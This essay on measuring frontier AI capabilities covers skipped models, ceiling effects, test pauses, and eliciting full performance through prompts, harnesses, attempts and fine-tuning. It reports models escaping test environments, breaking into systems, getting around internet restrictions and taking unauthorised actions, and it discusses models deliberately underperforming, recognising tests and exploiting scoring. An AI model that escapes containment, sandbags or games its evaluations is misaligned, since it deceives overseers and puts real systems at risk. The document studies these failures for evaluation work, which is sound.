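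METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because a result may appear long after a model's release or never. It prioritizes tests used to assess risks from autonomous AI, and has named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the page's last logged update as of 6 October 2026 was on 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who took the page's top score as the state of the art on 6 October was relying on a test from March. If time horizons double every four months, they more than triple over that period. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

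Leaving a model out can be reasonable. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had time horizons under the old one. Some of the rest were no longer available, and some needed major changes to the harness. Others had been far behind the best models when they came out, so new estimates were unlikely to change the trend. METR knew which models were weak because it had already measured all 33, whereas an evaluator who skips a new model because its predecessor did badly is only guessing that the new one is weak too.

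Reasonable guesses about which models to skip can add up to a large risk. Suppose an evaluator skips ten models in a year, and each has only a 5% chance of being better than the best model she tested. If those chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten was better.

### When one model can stand in for another

Evaluators save the most work when they can treat a new model as a small step from one they have tested. METR made a careful argument of this kind in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had earlier concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to produce either AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. METR defined incremental development as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change to the model's architecture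 or to what it could access and do.

Several kinds of evidence suggested that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such a step. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and other benchmarks also showed a mild improvement. METR gave it two software projects that would probably take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and it failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. OpenAI said the model's abilities were in line with the increase in computing power used to train it.

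METR then extrapolated to models it had not tested. It resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models, projected each one forward and took a value near the top of the range. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger, partly because AI agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

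METR pointed out that its own definition was circular. If a small step means a small gain in capability, an evaluator has to test a model to know whether it is a small step. METR decided to define future predictions by inputs such as elapsed time or computing power, which the evaluator can know before testing.

The inference also fails if the trend changes, and METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. The pace at Anthropic had probably changed already, since METR later dated the near-doubling of the company's rate of progress to October 2025. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The early version of Mythos Preview that METR tested in March 2026 was already above 13 hours 25 minutes,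 so anyone who had taken the forecast as a limit for the whole field would have been wrong within five months. This doesn't refute the forecast itself, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks.

Small steps also accumulate. In METR's original estimates, the time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 1.47. Three untested steps of that size would multiply the time horizon by 3.2. In METR's revised estimates, the factor is 1.77, which would compound to 5.5 over three steps. An evaluator should therefore compare a new model with the last one she tested, even if the developer describes it as a minor update to a more recent model.

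Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are more sceptical of such inferences in *Declare and Justify*. Developers often plan to watch for early signs of a dangerous ability and stop when they appear. This works only if the signs always come first, the gap in computing power between sign and danger is large enough, and tests are frequent enough to fall within that gap. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap, or even whether there will be one. Their argument is strong against forecasts that span a whole generation of models, but weaker for a minor update with the same architecture, tools and training methods, where a few quick tests can confirm that little has changed.

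### Tests halted for safety

Evaluators may also stop testing because the tests are dangerous. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet and broken into other systems during cyber evaluations, and blamed an outside tester's misconfigured environment. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly. It announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed.

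Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* lists the conditions for restarting the tests. Outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must keep them on isolated systems with no internet access by default, check those systems before starting, and monitor the models throughout. Anthropic also added a classifier that detects escape attempts and stops the test.

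The pause left outsiders with older evidence than Anthropic, whose internal tests restarted sooner. If the pause lasted four weeks and time horizons double every four months, time horizons would have grown by about 17% during the pause. This assumes that development continued. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training exercises, but Dey describes its response as narrower than that of OpenAI, which had slowed much of its model development in August.

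In late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Pausing training and testing together distorts capability estimates less than pausing testing alone, because the models don't improve while nobody is measuring them. But OpenAI needed some tests to find out whether its new safeguards worked.

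It is harder to tell when this pause ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with a system card, so it had probably resumed evaluations by then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% from September. Some of that use may have been of less capable models, so the increase doesn't show when the pause ended.

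The most informative cyber tests are often the riskiest. When the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems. A fully isolated test would have protected those systems but might not have revealed this behaviour. To lose less knowledge after an accident, an evaluator can halt only the kind of test that failed and continue offline tests of the same skill. She should also set a date for reviewing the halt and list the models that went untested so she can test them later.

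### When the tasks are too easy

A test has a ceiling effect when it contains too few hard tasks to measure how capable a strong model is. Suppose a test has 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, and two models solve all the easy ones. One model solves hard tasks 40% of the time and the other 80%. Their expected scores are 97 and 99, only two points apart, although the better model is twice as likely to solve a hard task. The better model also has a one-in-seven chance of scoring no higher than the other, which would almost never happen with 50 hard tasks.

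METR's time horizons are especially sensitive to this problem. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time each task takes people, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. If the model solves nearly every task, there is little evidence about where the curve falls.

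The January 2026 revision expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that would take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a time horizon of 5.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 13.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with 12 hours, but its interval ran from 5.3 to 60.6. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. When METR later tested Mythos Preview, it could report only "at least 16 hours", and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

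The choice of statistical method also matters more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. Repeating the same tasks would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the lack of harder tasks.

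An evaluator can estimate the ceiling of her task suite before a model reaches it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR imagined a composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that seemed faulty. METR cautions that these figures are too high for any real agent, since the method picks whichever agent was luckiest on each task. The figures still gave a rough idea of how far GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, was from the suite's ceiling.

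Other suites have reached their limits too. The *Think Fast* project measures how well models do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra solved so much of the project's suite that its time horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year earlier than forecast, but the suite could no longer measure how far past 7 minutes it was.

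Hacking tests became outdated even sooner. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. He said the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust the standard tests. But others were replacing those tests too. In June, the testing firm Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether models can run code on a remote machine, gain extra permissions and reach a restricted network.

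Adding tasks helps only if they have the right difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore increases difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. An evaluator of strong models would learn little from another fifty 10-minute tasks.

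### Tasks that are easy to score

The choice of tasks can also make estimates too high. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases the selection towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research, where AI did much worse than METR's trend would suggest.

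METR's November 2026 update supports part of his argument. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

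These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates. Leaving out long programming tasks hides how much the best models can do in programming, while leaving out tasks that require judgement makes models look better at research as a whole than they are. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. An evaluator who tested only one of these kinds of task could reach a very different estimate depending on which one they chose.

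### How testing effort affects detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how the amount of testing affects the gap between a system's true and detected capability. The model assumes that evaluators can rank dangerous abilities on a single scale from mild to severe. A test can detect an ability only at or below the system's true level, and may miss it even then. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

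The detection rate, r, measures how thoroughly the evaluator tests around each level. If the system's true level is T, the probability that her estimate is no higher than some lower level y is

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T.

If the detection rate is a constant k at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than g levels is e^(−kg). The average shortfall approaches 1/k as the system improves, so doubling the detection rate halves the average shortfall.

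In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at level 5. They compare two programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. They then suppose that both run out of resources for new tests, so the detection rate above level 6 falls to 0.1 for both. Rates of 2 and 0.5 match the results they report, and the formula gives the other figures in the table.

| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Average shortfall when the true level is 10 | Chance of never detecting that the system passed level 5 |
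|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 levels | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 levels | 8% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.6 levels | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 levels | 41% |

The third programme tests thoroughly up to level 6 and usually detects that the system has passed the threshold. Yet when the system reaches level 10, the programme's average estimate is only 6.4. Its early results would have been accurate, which could lead its staff to trust the later ones too much. If the threshold were higher than the level where testing drops off, both programmes would have a more than 80% chance of missing it.

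Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to the current estimate and tests well above it. If an evaluator spends the whole budget on tests near an estimate that is already too low, she will aim the next tests too low, and the error will grow. If she tests only at the danger threshold, she won't see a system approaching it and may conclude that she has plenty of time. If she starts late, she must also build the same tests in less time, and she will know less about how fast capabilities are rising.

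The exact figures depend on assumptions that the researchers say are unlikely to hold in practice, and the researchers could not derive detection rates from real evaluations. Real abilities don't fit neatly on one scale, as OpenAI's uneven success rates show. The model also excludes false alarms, so it cannot show whether more testing would produce some overestimates. It is most useful for comparing plans, such as seeing how much a programme loses if it stops writing harder tests.

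### Rules for choosing tests, and their costs

A team can reduce the influence of its expectations by deciding in advance what will trigger a full evaluation. For example, it could test a developer's best available model whenever the computing power used in training has doubled since the last model it tested, three months have passed, or a quick benchmark shows a gain of a set size. It should act on whichever comes first, because each trigger has a weakness. A trigger based on computing power can miss gains from better training methods. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so this trigger alone could have missed it. A benchmark trigger stops working when models reach the benchmark's ceiling.

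Elapsed time is the least error-prone trigger, but using it requires a lot of resources. The table is based on the assumptions that time horizons double every four months and that each evaluation takes two weeks.

| Time between evaluations | Growth in time horizon before the next one | Weeks of testing per year for each developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 24 |
| 3 months | 68% | 8 |
| 6 months | 183% | 4 |

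A team that covers four developers would need 32 weeks a year to test each one every three months. Monthly tests would take 96 weeks, so the team would need at least two groups working in parallel.

The team should also reserve some of its evaluation slots for exploratory tests, since even a small share prevents it from abandoning a strong system for good. A team that can do 26 evaluations a year would set aside about three if it reserved one slot in ten. That leaves three fewer tests for models that already look important, and most of the exploratory tests will find nothing. Managers will be tempted to take the exploratory slots back when a major release arrives, so someone other than the person who schedules the major releases should control those slots.

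The team can choose at random among the systems and tasks that nobody considers a priority. Suppose it has set aside 40 tasks because it expects a model to succeed at only 5% of them, and it tries ten at random. The team has about a 1% chance of seeing three or more successes if its expectation is right, and about a 60% chance if the true rate is 30%. Random choice also gives every task a known chance of being tested, so the team can correct its averages later. But it is a poor way to find one exceptional system. If one of ten neglected models is unusually strong and the team tests two at random, it has only a 20% chance of picking the strong one.

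Keeping harder tasks in reserve protects against ceiling effects. A team could start writing new tasks when the best model solves half of its hardest group, well before the results become unusable. Long tasks are expensive because people have to complete them too. If three skilled people each spend 16 hours on a task, timing 20 tasks takes 960 hours, or about half a working year for one person. The team could save money by estimating the times, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but errors in those estimates would affect every time horizon near the top of the scale.

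New tasks can also change the results for old models. When METR revised its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although METR estimated fewer models with the new suite. A team that adds harder tasks should therefore plan to retest some older models, or it may mistake a change in the test for a change in the pace of progress.

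Finally, the team should write down a reason for each omission. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review them. The same practice would suit decisions not to test. An entry might read: "Not tested, because it scored two points above its predecessor on our short test and the developer reports no change in training method. Reconsider in three months." An entry takes a few minutes to write and lets a reviewer check later whether the reason was sound. Some entries will have to stay private, since a public list of untested dangerous abilities could give attackers ideas. If the reason is a safety halt, the entry should also state which safeguards must be in place before the test goes ahead.

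## Drawing out a model's full performance

The same model can score differently on the same tasks depending on how evaluators run the test. Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems in machine learning, and reported a score of 0.21. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same problems. When Anthropic tested the next version, Sonnet 3.7, the score rose only to 0.24, a tenth of the difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* collected such cases in June 2025, though its author calls them cherry-picked. Anthropic also noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of the gap may come from scoring.

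*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a capability score without its elicitation conditions describes only one way of setting up a test. Readers often aren't told those conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring, and found that all three were weak at listing how the developer had elicited the results.

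An evaluator can save money by starting with the cheap steps. She can usually deal with refusals and bad prompts in days, whereas building a new harness takes weeks, and large amounts of computing or extra training may cost more than the rest of the test.

### Refusals and safeguards

A model that declines a task scores zero, the same as a model that cannot do it. An evaluator can tell the two apart by setting a harmless task that needs the same skill. If a model finds half the flaws in a practice program but none in a water plant's software, it is probably refusing, perhaps without saying so.

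A helpful-only version, if the developer will provide one, removes most of this problem. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a general reluctance to do harm shows up throughout a model's training, so developers will probably remove it if they include some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. Reluctance that appears only on a few important tasks could survive, because the training might not include those tasks.

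Evaluators need scores both with and without safeguards. Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but refusals and classifiers stop it on nine tasks in ten, so it scores 6% with safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards could also score 6%, but the risks are very different, because anyone who steals the stronger model or gets around its safeguards has a system that succeeds 60% of the time. Publishing only the 60% score would overstate what ordinary customers can do with the model. The difference between the two scores also shows how much safety depends on the safeguards.

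Obstacles unrelated to a model's skill can also stop it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions failures of the testing infrastructure and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A person can clear these by hand in a test of a few long tasks, but not across hundreds. She should log each intervention so readers can see whether she only restarted a server or gave the model an idea.

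### Prompts

When a prompt is poor, the transcripts show the model giving up early, misunderstanding the task, or reaching the right answer but writing it in a format that the scoring program rejects. AI Lab Watch points out that real-world users can fix such problems, so these failures are weak evidence of what the model can do for them.

Evaluators can estimate how much a score understates a model's performance by reading a sample of its failed attempts. Suppose a model scores 40%, and an evaluator reads 30 of its failed attempts and finds that six gave the correct answer in the wrong format. If the sample is typical, a fifth of all failures should have counted as successes, and the true score is about 52%. That 12-point error is larger than most differences between successive models, and an evaluator could find it in an afternoon.

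Prompts can also hold a model back by making it work as a person would. According to Redwood Research, AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. A prompt that told them to plan carefully and check once at the end would suit a human engineer better than a model that can quickly try many variations. It is therefore worth testing at least one prompt that states the goal and the scoring rule but leaves the method open.

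### Tools and the harness

The best-known case of a weak harness is Meta's 2024 test of hacking skill. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested several leading models of the time, including GPT-4, on a range of security tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows was 5%. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, designed Project Naptime to reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. Barnett and Thiergart report that the success rate rose to 100% with Naptime. The new harness accounted for 66 percentage points of the rise, and extra attempts accounted for the other 29.

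Meta had taken its low scores as evidence that the models lacked dangerous hacking ability. AI Lab Watch agrees that GPT-4 Turbo was not dangerous, but considers Meta's argument completely wrong. The re-test also showed that the original tasks left little room to measure stronger models. *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark, uses 898 flaws from real software, including the Linux kernel, and varies the security protections to measure how much each one hinders the agent. Frontier models can exploit a non-trivial fraction of the flaws.

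Harnesses still make a large difference to scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

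The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing Astra with other models under equal conditions. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, so Astra was roughly twice as successful. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness, which is software that its developer designed for it. Comparing that score with Opus 5's 30% exaggerates the difference between the models, because nobody gave Opus 5 the same help. But 62.7% understates Astra's capability, since it can solve nearly all of the environments with the harness. The Next Web's headline was that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model". That is a fair objection to using the number in a ranking, but an attacker or a customer who can get the harness will use it with the model.

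A developer's harness isn't always the best one for its model. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse with OpenAI's Codex harness than with METR's own. An evaluator should therefore try at least two harnesses on a small set of practice tasks. A harness may be poor if the model repeats a command that has already failed, tries to use a tool it doesn't have, or loses track of what it found an hour earlier. Old scores may also be too low. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) notes in a footnote that Gemini 1.5 Pro had become much better at the company's hacking challenges since its original report, probably because Google had improved the model's later training and its harness. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original score would have credited the new model with some of that gain.

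### Number of attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% success rate per attempt therefore has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models a single attempt at AI research tasks by mid-2025.

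Google DeepMind's RE-Bench results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much a score can depend on the number of attempts allowed. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the weak solution that the model starts with and 1 is a good solution by a human expert. AI Lab Watch reports that the company first gave the model a score of about 0.15, then raised it to about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. In the 9 May 2025 version of the model card, Google gives the new score as 0.73 and explains that it recalculated the score using METR's methodology. That method gives an agent a total of 32 hours for a problem, for example as 43 runs of 45 minutes, and counts the best run.

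Both scores can be accurate. Suppose 3% of runs match the expert's solution and score 1, while the rest score 0.12. The average run scores about 0.15, but 43 runs have a 73% chance of including at least one that scores 1, so the expected best score is about 0.76. The low score is what someone can expect from a single run, and the high score is what she can expect if she can run the model all day and keep the best result.

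Google changed the number, but the corrected card still describes the model as reaching roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and still uses its poor median performance to argue that it probably could not speed up much of AI research. That argument would be sound if researchers ran the model only once on each problem, but they can run it many times and use the best result, at least on problems where they can measure which result is best. On one RE-Bench problem the agent cannot see its own score, so it could not pick its best run and an average is the fairer figure.

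More attempts help less when a model's successes are concentrated on a few tasks. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model, reached medal standard in 16.9% of a set of machine-learning competitions on one attempt and 34.1% within eight. With the same 16.9% chance in every competition, it would have reached that standard in 77% of them within eight attempts. It evidently had little chance of a medal in most of the competitions, and repeated attempts helped only in those where it was already capable of earning one.

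An evaluator who has made ten attempts at each task can calculate the result for any smaller number of attempts without running the model again. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, repeatedly draws k of the ten attempts at random and averages the best score from each draw. For a task with three successes in ten, two attempts give a 53% chance of at least one success, and five give 92%. Publishing the results for every number of attempts lets readers choose the figure that matches their situation.

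They also need to know how the user will choose among several answers. A programmer can run a set of tests on ten candidate programs and keep one that passes. For a mathematical question, she can take the most common answer. Google's card lists Grok 3, xAI's model, at 77.3% on a 2025 mathematics contest with one attempt and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. But someone who asks for ten business plans may be unable to tell which is best, in which case the single-attempt score better reflects the performance she would get.

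### Computing budget

Extra attempts cannot make up for attempts that are too short. Suppose a task has ten steps and each takes a model a million tokens. With a limit of five million tokens per attempt, the model will fail every time, even with a thousand attempts. In the records, these cases appear as long tasks with no successes, where the model was still making progress when its attempts ended. An evaluator can find them quickly by counting how many failed attempts reached the token limit.

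She can then run a sample of tasks with three budgets, each four times as large as the one before. If success rises from 20% to 30% and then to 40%, a further increase might also help, and the 40% reflects the budget as much as the model. If it rises from 20% to 30% and then only to 31%, more tokens will probably add little with that harness, though a better harness might make them useful again. METR saw little gain beyond five million tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that what a model keeps in its context can matter a great deal on a long task.

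How much an evaluator should spend on each attempt at a task depends on what the model's users could afford. At $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500. That is too much to spend on drafting a letter, but little to a criminal who hopes to extort a million dollars from a company. If the evaluator stopped at $10 an attempt because her budget ran out, she would miss what the criminal could do with the model.

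### Training for the task

The most expensive step is to train the model further on tasks like those in the test. This training can teach the model an unfamiliar format or tool. Barnett and Thiergart cite work in which improvements made after the main training let models match much larger ones. Further training is also the main way to recover performance that a model withholds. A model may be withholding performance if it does worse than its weaker predecessor, or fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind. Redwood Research treats the absence of such irregularities as some evidence against deliberate underperformance, though the evidence is weak when nobody knows how to predict the ability being tested.

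To recover withheld performance, the evaluator splits her tasks into a training set and a test set. She trains the model to do well on the training set, either by showing it good solutions (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding its own best attempts (reinforcement learning), and then measures it on the test set. According to Redwood Research, this works only if a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, the training penalises it for holding back, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

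The last condition may be easy to meet. "Do your best" is a simple lesson, and developers can remove a model's refusals with very few examples, so removing deliberate underperformance may not take many either. The other conditions are harder to meet. If there are only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, the one task on which the model holds back may never appear in training. Human examples may be worse than what the model can do, and imitating them would then teach it to do no better than the humans. Reinforcement learning avoids that problem but can reward only strategies that the model tries. A supervisor can get round this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

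Researchers can test the elicitation procedure on a model whose ability they already know. According to Redwood Research, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, by Greenblatt and co-authors, takes this approach. Researchers deliberately build a model that underperforms, then check whether elicitation restores its performance. If the model can score 70%, but scores 10% when restricted and 64% after training, the procedure has recovered nine-tenths of the difference. An evaluation team that recovers only a third of the difference on such a model should not draw conclusions from a real model's failure.

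Success on these models is less conclusive. All of them underperform because someone built them to, and a model that came to do so by itself might respond differently to training. Researchers also cannot check whether they have recovered an ability that nobody has ever seen the model use. Redwood Research judged in its post that the models of the time were not capable enough to underperform selectively. But in a more recent post, written after METR's spring 2026 assessment of four developers, it described current tests of whether models can act covertly as weak, because models probably recognise that they are being tested, the testers may have elicited too little of their ability, and the models could plausibly be underperforming on purpose.

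### Can a failed test ever rule out an ability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, partly because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has reached the model's best performance. Scores on some benchmarks have risen steadily even though the underlying model stayed the same. They add that a model that is mediocre at each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt, and an evaluator who had tested the parts separately would have seen nothing alarming.

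Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that establishes an upper bound only on what particular models will do in a particular deployment, where neither the models nor their surroundings change. The evaluator's team stands in for the people she is worried about. If her team has at least as much skill, time and access as those people and cannot get the model to do the task, those people probably can't either. For example, a hundred full-time testers do nearly six person-years of work in three weeks, more than five amateurs could do in a year.

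The two accounts differ less on human misuse than their wording suggests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle show that a model gives attackers no extra help, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding its abilities. They think current tests are extremely likely to fall short of this, and they doubt that any team could match a hostile government. Testers can gain an advantage from tools that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models and fine-tuning, but they lose it if someone steals the model.

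The bound also becomes less reliable as methods improve, and Redwood Research acknowledges that no team can stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world. It proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance and responding if the model has become dangerous. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, but once the developer has published it for anyone to download, a worrying result from a later evaluation comes too late to withdraw it.

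The disagreement is about AI systems that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a system could use abilities that no human tester had discovered, so comparing testers with attackers doesn't help. Redwood Research regards how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question, and would use training and stress tests to answer it. Redwood's approach seems better for abilities that people can recognise and reward, since a team can measure how often its methods work. It has little answer to Barnett and Thiergart's objection when the abilities exceed those of the people doing the training.

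### When the best result is too good

Trying many ways to draw out a model's best performance can also lead evaluators to overestimate it, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 100 fresh questions each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%, the highest score will average about 49%.

*Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI models that simulate human societies, states that performance estimates are too low when researchers try too few configurations and too high when they run each one too few times. It recommends reporting the number of configurations and the number of runs of each whenever researchers compare systems tested with different budgets.

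The remedy is to choose the prompt and measure its performance on different data. The evaluator picks the best prompt using half the questions, runs it on the other half, and reports only the second score. In the example, that second score would average 40%. RE-Bench needs a similar precaution because its measurements vary from run to run. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* advises measuring a selected solution again before relying on its score.

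When a task has a reliable check, a single success is a real solution even if the model got lucky. With a faulty check, though, each extra attempt raises the chance of a false success. If a scoring program wrongly passes 2% of failures, 50 failed attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. A person should therefore examine the best attempts as well as the failures. On RE-Bench, Google staff read the best, median and worst attempts and checked that the best had used a plausible approach instead of exploiting the scoring.

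In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both errors at once. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks and collected ten answers from each model to every question. They then asked how well a user would score by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. The best single model's score underestimates this, because different models are good at different questions.

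The obvious way to calculate it is to take, for each question, the model with the highest observed success rate. This overestimates the answer. If all 21 models have a true success rate of 50% on some question, the luckiest of them will get about 79% of its ten answers right. The size of this error grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of answers from each. For normally distributed scores, Fowler and colleagues give it as approximately

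σ × √(2 ln L ÷ G),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score, L is the number of models and G is the number of answers from each. Four times as many answers would halve it.

They corrected for it in two ways. First, they calculated the inflated score using different numbers of answers, fitted a curve to its decline, and extrapolated it to unlimited answers. They found that the simple version of this curve needs at least 50 answers from each model, so with ten they had to use a more flexible one. Second, they used a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and topic, and each model's aptitude for each topic. Both methods involve judgement, and they checked them on artificial data where they knew the correct result.

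| How Fowler and colleagues calculated the score | Average over 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% |
| Best model for each question, without correction | 89.4% |
| Best model for each question, corrected for luck | 88.8% |
| One answer from every model, with a perfect judge picking the best | 91.7% |
| Ten answers from every model, with a perfect judge picking the best | 95.2% |

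Luck accounted for only 0.6 points of the apparent seven-point gain because models were mostly consistent. About 92% of the time, a model's ten answers to a question were either all right or all wrong. The error was larger on harder tests, reaching 4.5 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Luck also made the combined system look about a third cheaper than it was.

The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The figure is an average reduction in errors, and achieving it requires ten answers from each of 21 models and a judge that is free and never wrong. Those answers cost about 55 times as much as a single run of the best model. With a perfect judge, ten random guesses at a four-option multiple-choice question would succeed 94% of the time, so perfect scores under this assumption prove little. The paper also makes a more modest claim, that choosing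 the right model for each question reduces errors by 54%. This figure is the average of the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so a rise in score from 98.8% to 99.5% counts for more than one from 35.8% to 49.1%. The reduction is 36% when calculated from the average scores in the table. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

An evaluator testing one model should use Fowler and colleagues' method but set aside their headline result. If she treats her prompts and harnesses as they treat their 21 models, she can estimate how much of her best score is due to luck.

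### When to stop

The evaluator should set a stopping rule before she sees any results, or she will be tempted to stop when the answer suits her. If the question is whether the model can do some dangerous task at all, she can stop at the first success that a person has confirmed. If the model keeps failing, she can stop when all of these hold:

- She has dealt with refusals, tried several prompts and at least two harnesses, and fine-tuned the model if the people she is worried about could do so.
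- In a random sample of 30 failed attempts, no more than three failed for a reason she could fix, such as a broken tool or a wrong format.
- Quadrupling the tokens, or the number of attempts, no longer raises the score by an amount that would change the conclusion.
- Her team has put in at least as much skilled work as those people could.
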